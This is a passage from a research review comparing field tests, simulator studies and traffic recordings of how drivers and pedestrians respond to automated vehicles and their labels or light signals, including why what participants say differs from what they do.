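Drivers in Maryland, California and Germany may have overlooked or misunderstood a signal. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a field test near Rozenburg in the Netherlands in which researchers first showed participants pictures of a car in its ordinary and automated versions, so that they could recognize the automated one. The participants, 18 men, then drove their own cars along a quiet, straight road with a 60 km/h limit, where they repeatedly met the same Toyota Prius. Sometimes it looked ordinary, and at other times it had a "Self-driving" sticker and a fake lidar sensor on the roof, and its driver held the wheel lower down.

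In each run, the participant first waited at the edge of a parking lot as the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered a hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it. He then followed the Prius for about a kilometer. Finally, the Prius slowed down, which encouraged him to overtake.

Participants were willing to pull out into significantly smaller gaps in front of the apparently automated car than in front of the ordinary one. Their following distance did not differ significantly between the two cars. Half of them kept a longer gap behind the automated car, and half kept a shorter one. Soni and colleagues suggest that the results differ because drivers control the gap themselves when following, but when pulling out they depend on the car behind to keep a safe distance. Participants seem to have trusted the automated car to do that.

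Before the last three runs with the labelled car, participants read a short text about it. Nine read that it drove very safely and could fully detect its surroundings. The average gap they would accept then fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, or about 14 meters less distance to the approaching car. After overtaking, they pulled back in 1.3 seconds ahead of the Prius on average, compared with 1.7 seconds in runs without any information. Eight others read that the car sometimes failed to detect things, and their behavior did not change significantly. Some participants said they felt safe because they could see a person in the driver's seat.

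What people believe about automated cars can change how they respond to a label, though the groups were small. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and they showed when they would pull out by lowering a hand rather than by driving into the road.

The difference between the labelled and ordinary cars may also be partly due to practice. Every participant did his trial run with the ordinary car, when he had the least experience and was perhaps most cautious. The analysis seems to include these trial runs, because it contains 69 gap measurements for the ordinary car and the three later runs could have supplied only 54. *Field test dataset on human driven vehicles' behaviour in mixed traffic* (Reddy, Farah and van Arem, 2025) makes the processed data available, so other researchers may be able to check whether the result holds without the trial runs.

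In an article for a student magazine, Soni recalls that participants thought the car drove differently when it was labelled as self-driving, although the same person drove it the same way each time. A label may therefore change how people interpret a car's movement. Many participants also said they were more cautious around the labelled car, yet they accepted smaller gaps in front of it.

*Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) separated the effect of recognizing an automated car from the effect of how it drives. In the experiment, 10 drivers in China followed an automated car and a human-driven one. When they couldn't tell the cars apart, they followed both in much the same way. When they could, some stayed closer to the automated car, some stayed farther back, and others made no change.

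Zhao and colleagues attribute these differences to how much each driver trusted the technology. The study had only 10 participants, so the size of each group is weak evidence of how common each reaction is. But drivers in Maryland could have split in a similar way, with some moving closer to the labelled car and others dropping back, even if the overall tailgating rate doesn't show it.

Not every experiment has found an effect. Soni and colleagues cite a simulator study by Fuest and colleagues (2020) in which marking automated cars made no difference to how participants drove.

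### Cutting in ahead of Waymo's cars

Recordings from Waymo's cars cover far more encounters than any staged test, and they show other drivers in everyday traffic. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used a public collection of these recordings to compare 706 cases in which a driver cut in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 in which a driver cut in ahead of a nearby human-driven vehicle.

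| Measure | Ahead of a Waymo car | Ahead of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car moving in | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers typically left Waymo's cars 2 meters less room, and the difference was about the same in cases at similar speeds. But the tightest gaps, under 5 meters, were less common ahead of Waymo's cars. If drivers were taking advantage of the cars' caution, one might expect more of these gaps.

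Alhuraish and colleagues see the higher speed of the drivers moving in as further evidence of exploitation. But a short gap is less dangerous when the driver moving in is faster than the car behind, because the gap is growing. In more than nine in ten of the Waymo cases, the gap was not shrinking when the driver entered the lane.

The comparison can't show whether drivers acted differently because they recognized the Waymo car. Its roof sensors were visible throughout, so there was no ordinary-looking automated car to compare it with. Waymo's cars also tend to leave more space in front of them than human drivers do, and that space may attract drivers who would have pulled in ahead of any car that left as much. Some of the events may not have been normal lane changes, which usually take several seconds. The median event lasted 0.6 seconds, barely above the researchers' 0.5-second minimum.

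In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) studied 7,636 lane changes from the same collection. They warn of inaccuracies in the data and present their work mainly as a demonstration of method. They classed a larger share of Waymo's cars than of human drivers as cooperative, both when changing lanes and when another vehicle moved in ahead of them. Drivers who often meet these cars could learn to expect cooperation. Yet the gains and losses the researchers estimated for each side rarely matched those in Millard-Ball's game of chicken.

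## Comparing what people say with what they do

In both Dutch field experiments, with drivers near Rozenburg and pedestrians in Delft, what many people said about a "self-driving" label did not match how they reacted to it. Neither experiment was designed to look for this mismatch, but a few researchers have studied it directly, either by comparing people's ratings of a car with when they crossed in front of it, or by running the same crossing task in a simulator and on a real road.

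### Confidence and crossing at one crosswalk

At the University of Alcalá in Spain, Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues had 32 people cross a real crosswalk in front of a car that was driving itself (*Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). A backup driver sat behind the wheel, but participants knew the driver would step in only in an emergency.

The car had a light strip on its front bumper, which the researchers demonstrated beforehand. Red meant the car was driving at its normal speed, and green meant it had detected something in its path and was responding. Participants stood with their backs to the road, turned around on cue as the car approached at 30 km/h, and crossed when they were ready. The car did not stop in a warm-up run but always stopped in the next four, which participants didn't know in advance. In those four runs, it braked either gently from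 40 meters away or harder from 20 meters, with the strip on or off.

After each run, participants rated on a seven-point scale how confident they were that the car would stop for them. The light raised the average rating from 5.3 to 6.2 when the car braked gently and from 4.7 to 5.3 when it braked late. Both increases were statistically significant. The researchers also recorded how far away the car was when each person entered its lane. The light led people to enter earlier when the car braked gently, but made no detectable difference when it braked late.

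Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that people gave more weight to the car's movement than to the light, but other explanations are possible. In the late-braking runs, the strip stayed red for another 20 meters, or about 2.4 seconds, which may have made people hesitate and canceled out the effect of the green light. The light also raised confidence less in these runs, so its effect on crossing may have been too small to detect with 32 people. The researchers did not test whether the effect on crossing differed between the two braking styles.

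Without the light, people did not rate their confidence in the car significantly higher when it braked gently than when it braked late, but they did enter the lane while it was farther away. Part of this difference comes from using the car's distance to measure when people crossed. A car that brakes early is farther away at any given moment, so someone who sets off after the same number of seconds will appear to have crossed earlier.

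People's accounts of their own behavior can also be accurate. In the Leeds crossroads experiment, those who said the light band had influenced them did set off sooner when it was on, while the others did not. *Assessing crossing and communication behavior of pedestrians at urban streets* reports a field study in ordinary traffic in which pedestrians described their behavior much as it appeared on video. People instructed to interact with a research vehicle also crossed much like other pedestrians. But the pedestrians in the field study were describing familiar encounters, and people know more about how they react to an ordinary car than to a new kind of light.

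### Simulators compared with real roads

A simulator can be useful without reproducing real behavior exactly. Suppose everyone takes half a second longer to step out in a simulator than on a street, but a light on the vehicle makes them step out one second sooner in both places. The simulator has relative validity, because it reproduces the effect of the light, but not absolute validity, because it doesn't reproduce the actual times.

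Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, compared three settings, using ordinary cars without signals. Thirty people stood beside a test track near Munich, 30 stood in a projection room and 30 wore a headset. All were between 20 and 35. Two cars passed at 30 or 50 km/h, between one and five seconds apart, and participants stepped forward if they would have crossed between them. In this table, a crossing is unsafe if the second car would have hit a person walking at their usual speed:

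| Setting | Gaps people accepted | Unsafe crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Test track | 47.5% | 3.8% |
| Projection room | 45.0% | 11.5% |
| Headset | 36.0% | 2.8% |

People accepted a similar share of gaps in the projection room and on the test track, but three times as many of the crossings in the projection room were unsafe, partly because people set off later. For medium and large gaps, people in both simulators started roughly 0.4 to 0.6 seconds later than people on the track. That delay is about as long as the time many signals save, so crossing times from a simulator are a poor guide to those on a street.

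Participants' predictions of their own behavior were even less consistent. People on the track accepted the most gaps and tended to think they would take more risks in real traffic, while people in the simulators accepted fewer and tended to think they would be more careful. These predictions cannot both be right if the groups were otherwise alike.

Other researchers have found the opposite bias. Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, studied 30 people facing an approaching vehicle. According to Schneider and colleagues, participants stepped back at the last moment at which they would still have crossed. The vehicle was then about 2.8 seconds away in the real setting but only about 2 seconds away in a headset, which makes participants look bolder in virtual reality.

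Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in virtual reality may simply be slower to commit themselves. If so, whether a simulator seems to make people cautious or reckless depends partly on the task, because the same delay looks cautious when they are asked to step forward and reckless when they are asked to step back.

Neither comparison included an external signal. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) included one in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, which compared behaviour at the real Alcalá crosswalk with behaviour in a full-size virtual copy, using the same car, light strip and braking styles. They report results for 18 people aged 24 to 62. The real-road part belongs to the same field study as the experiment with 32 people, so it does not independently confirm that experiment's result.

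With the light off, people in the virtual reality headset waited until the car was closer before deciding to cross than they did on the real street, and they felt less safe. These differences largely disappeared with the light on, so the light had a larger effect in virtual reality. When the car braked late, the light led people to decide earlier in the headset but not on the street.

The researchers conclude that people relied more on the car's movement in reality and more on the light in virtual reality. Their main evidence compares crossing distance on the street with safety ratings in the headset. These are different measures, but each supports the conclusion when compared across the two settings. On the street, people decided to cross when the car was farther away if it braked gently without a light than if it braked late with one. In the headset, gentle braking no longer had this advantage.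 Safety ratings for the two runs were similar on the street, but in the headset people felt safer with late braking and a light.

The virtual light may have stood out more than the real one, and Martín Serrano and colleagues suggest adjusting its brightness to match. Some participants also didn't hear the virtual car's engine or find its braking threatening. Other headset experiments may have the same problem. For example, Alam and colleagues found that a light reassured people about as much as braking did, but this might not hold on a street, where people can hear a car and feel threatened by it.

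Simulators reproduce real behavior better on some other measures. In *Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool* (2023), people crossed at about the same speed in virtual reality as at the real location, though at Alcalá they walked slightly more slowly in the headset. *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians’ road crossing* reports that overall tendencies were similar in virtual reality and a field test, but that people behaved more safely in virtual reality. A match in walking speed is little evidence that a simulator also reproduces when people decide to set off, which is what a signal is most likely to change.

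### Text and virtual reality in crash dilemmas

Researchers cannot stage fatal crashes, so studies of whom a car should protect must compare one imagined situation with another. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) asked whether people make the same choices in a text survey as in virtual reality. Participants imagined driving toward two obstacles, one in each lane, and chose which to spare. The obstacles were people of different ages and sexes, though in the first study some were animals.

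In the first study, 43 people made these choices wearing a headset, within about four seconds, and 42 made them on an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone saw some dilemmas as realistic scenes and others as text. In the second study, 93 people used headsets and sometimes had only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to choose.

The methods gave broadly similar results. Across all conditions, participants spared children in about 90% of their choices, women and girls in about 60%, and elderly people in about 10%. In the second study, they valued elderly people more in the realistic scenes than in the text. The researchers suggest that the word "elderly" may have made age more noticeable, or that the virtual figures looked younger. Severe time pressure weakened the preference for younger people, because participants either misidentified the figures or had no time to weigh the choice.

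This suggests that a cheap text survey can often replace a headset for this purpose. It doesn't show that either method predicts what drivers do in real crashes, because participants knew that nobody could die in either version. If people choose what they think a good person would choose, they can do so equally well in text and in virtual reality, and both methods will give the same wrong answer. Sütfeld and colleagues checked for this with a questionnaire that measures how much people adapt their answers to social norms. They found at most small effects, but the questionnaire also relies on self-report.

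The choices also changed most under the conditions closest to a real emergency. A car at 50 km/h travels about 17 meters in 1.2 seconds, and a driver with so little time may not be choosing between victims. Even if researchers could predict drivers' choices perfectly, they would not learn from this what pedestrians expect an automated vehicle to do in a crash.

### Why answers and actions differ

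Participants usually face no consequences for a wrong answer. In *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle’s Driving* (Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler, 2020), 37 people wearing headsets watched a car whose speed did not make clear who would go first. When they pressed a button as soon as they thought they knew, 30% misread a car that was letting them go and 41% misread one that was going first. When the same people had to start walking instead, the error rates were 3% and 5%. Pressing a button encourages an early guess, while someone about to walk can wait until it is clear what the car will do.

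Real danger matters too. Fuest and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real car and a hidden driver, with videos of that car, and with videos of the virtual one. These are the results when the car clearly slowed to let the participant go first:

| Setting | Recognized that the car was yielding | Said they would cross |
|---|---|---|
| Real car, hidden driver | 100% | 52% |
| Virtual reality | 97% | 62% |
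| Video of the real car | 89% | 67% |
| Video of the virtual car | 96% | 85% |

Nearly everyone understood what the car was doing, but only about half would have crossed in front of the real one. Danger probably explains part of this reluctance, though the people who faced the real car were also older, averaging 41 years old, compared with 27 in virtual reality and 31 for the videos.

When the car's movement was unclear, people misread the yielding car in 77% of encounters with the real car, compared with 30% in virtual reality. Signals seem to help most when movement is hard to read, so a simulator that makes movement easier to read could understate the benefit of a light. At Alcalá, however, the virtual setting seemed to overstate the benefit. Fuest and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare results from different settings only to a limited extent.

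Experiments also draw attention to the signal. The Alcalá participants had seen the strip in all its colors before they crossed, and they had only one car to look at. By contrast, most of the Nottingham passersby who had been waiting to cross said they had not noticed the signal in time. Scripted scenes also lack everyday distractions, and repeating the same crossing can reduce people's motivation, as Schneider, Ratter and Bengler point out. A bored participant may pay less attention to the traffic even while looking at the light.

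Participants can often guess what the researchers hope to find. After each run at Alcalá, participants rated on a scale whether the light had improved their confidence. In the late-braking run, 21 of the 31 who answered gave a score above the midpoint, although the light had no detectable effect on when people crossed. Some may have felt more confident without acting on it, and others may have given a high score to be helpful.

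Brief exposure to an automated car can make people's trust look easier to gain than it is. After the Alcalá experiment, 24 of the 32 participants said they were more confident about encountering an automated car as a pedestrian, and only one was less confident. They had just seen the car stop for them four times in a row and had ridden in it. Nobody knows how they would have answered a month later, or after meeting a car that failed to yield.

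New things attract attention for reasons unrelated to safety. Half of the 18 people in the virtual crosswalk study had never worn a headset. Participants watched the car for much longer while crossing in the headset than on the street, and the researchers think this was partly because they were curious and entertained. Curiosity may also have slowed the Nottingham pedestrians.

Many participants are students or other volunteers. Ye and colleagues warn that their results from the two-lane road may not apply to children or older people, because most of their participants were young university students. Sütfeld and colleagues, whose participants were also mostly students, found that men and women in the crash dilemmas had about the same preference for sparing women. The Moral Machine, a large online survey, found this preference much stronger among women, and Sütfeld and colleagues attribute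 the difference to their sample.

These problems bias results in different directions. Drawing participants' attention to a light exaggerates its effect, while curiosity about it can delay crossing and hide a benefit. Researchers therefore can't correct a simulator result by subtracting a fixed amount.

### Results side by side

The table summarizes how signals affected each outcome. A blank cell means no study in that column measured the outcome. The survey cell for behavior is blank because a questionnaire can record only what people plan to do.

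| Outcome | Surveys | Simulators and videos | Staged encounters and field tests | Public roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk or safety | Intent: most people felt safer with a signal they imagined | Intent: usually felt safer, sometimes no change | Status: no detectable change in stress. Intent: felt safer | |
| Trust | Intent: most trusted the car more. Status: a required cue did not raise trust in the technology | Intent: higher while the signal was correct, lower after failures | Intent: more confident that the car would yield | |
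| Acceptance | Status: a required cue raised it among Republicans but not Democrats | | | |
| Behavior | | Intent: pedestrians often crossed sooner, but not at a zebra crossing or with signals in two lanes | Status: no detectable change for pedestrians, but drivers accepted smaller gaps. Intent: pedestrians sometimes crossed sooner | Status: drivers stared at large signs but barely changed their following distance near small lamps |

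The acceptance row has only one result, from people who imagined a rule without seeing a lamp. On public roads, researchers have measured what drivers do near a signal but not whether it makes them feel safer or trust the car more. They could connect drivers' behavior with their feelings by asking those who had just passed a car with its lamp on what they had noticed and how safe they had felt.

The most consistent finding across methods is that people relied heavily on the car's movement, whether or not the car had a light. This was true in simulators, at real crosswalks and in interviews. In both simulators and staged encounters, a correct intent signal often led people to cross sooner.

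Some results look contradictory only because the studies addressed different questions. The signs in Delft identified the car as automated and had no effect on when pedestrians stepped back, while the pulsing lights in Munich indicated that the car was yielding and brought crossings forward by almost a second. The small effect of Mercedes-Benz's lamps on following distance doesn't contradict the Munich result either, because a driver following a car on a highway is not deciding whether to step in front of it. That small effect is also consistent with 86% of British adults wanting automated vehicles to be identifiable, since people may want to know who is driving without planning to do anything differently.

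When the car braked late at Alcalá, the light led participants to decide to cross sooner in virtual reality but not on the street. These results are harder to reconcile, because the task, the braking and the light's message were the same in both settings. With 18 participants, chance could explain the difference. If a larger experiment confirmed it, designers who tested a light only in virtual reality would overestimate how much it helps when a car brakes late.
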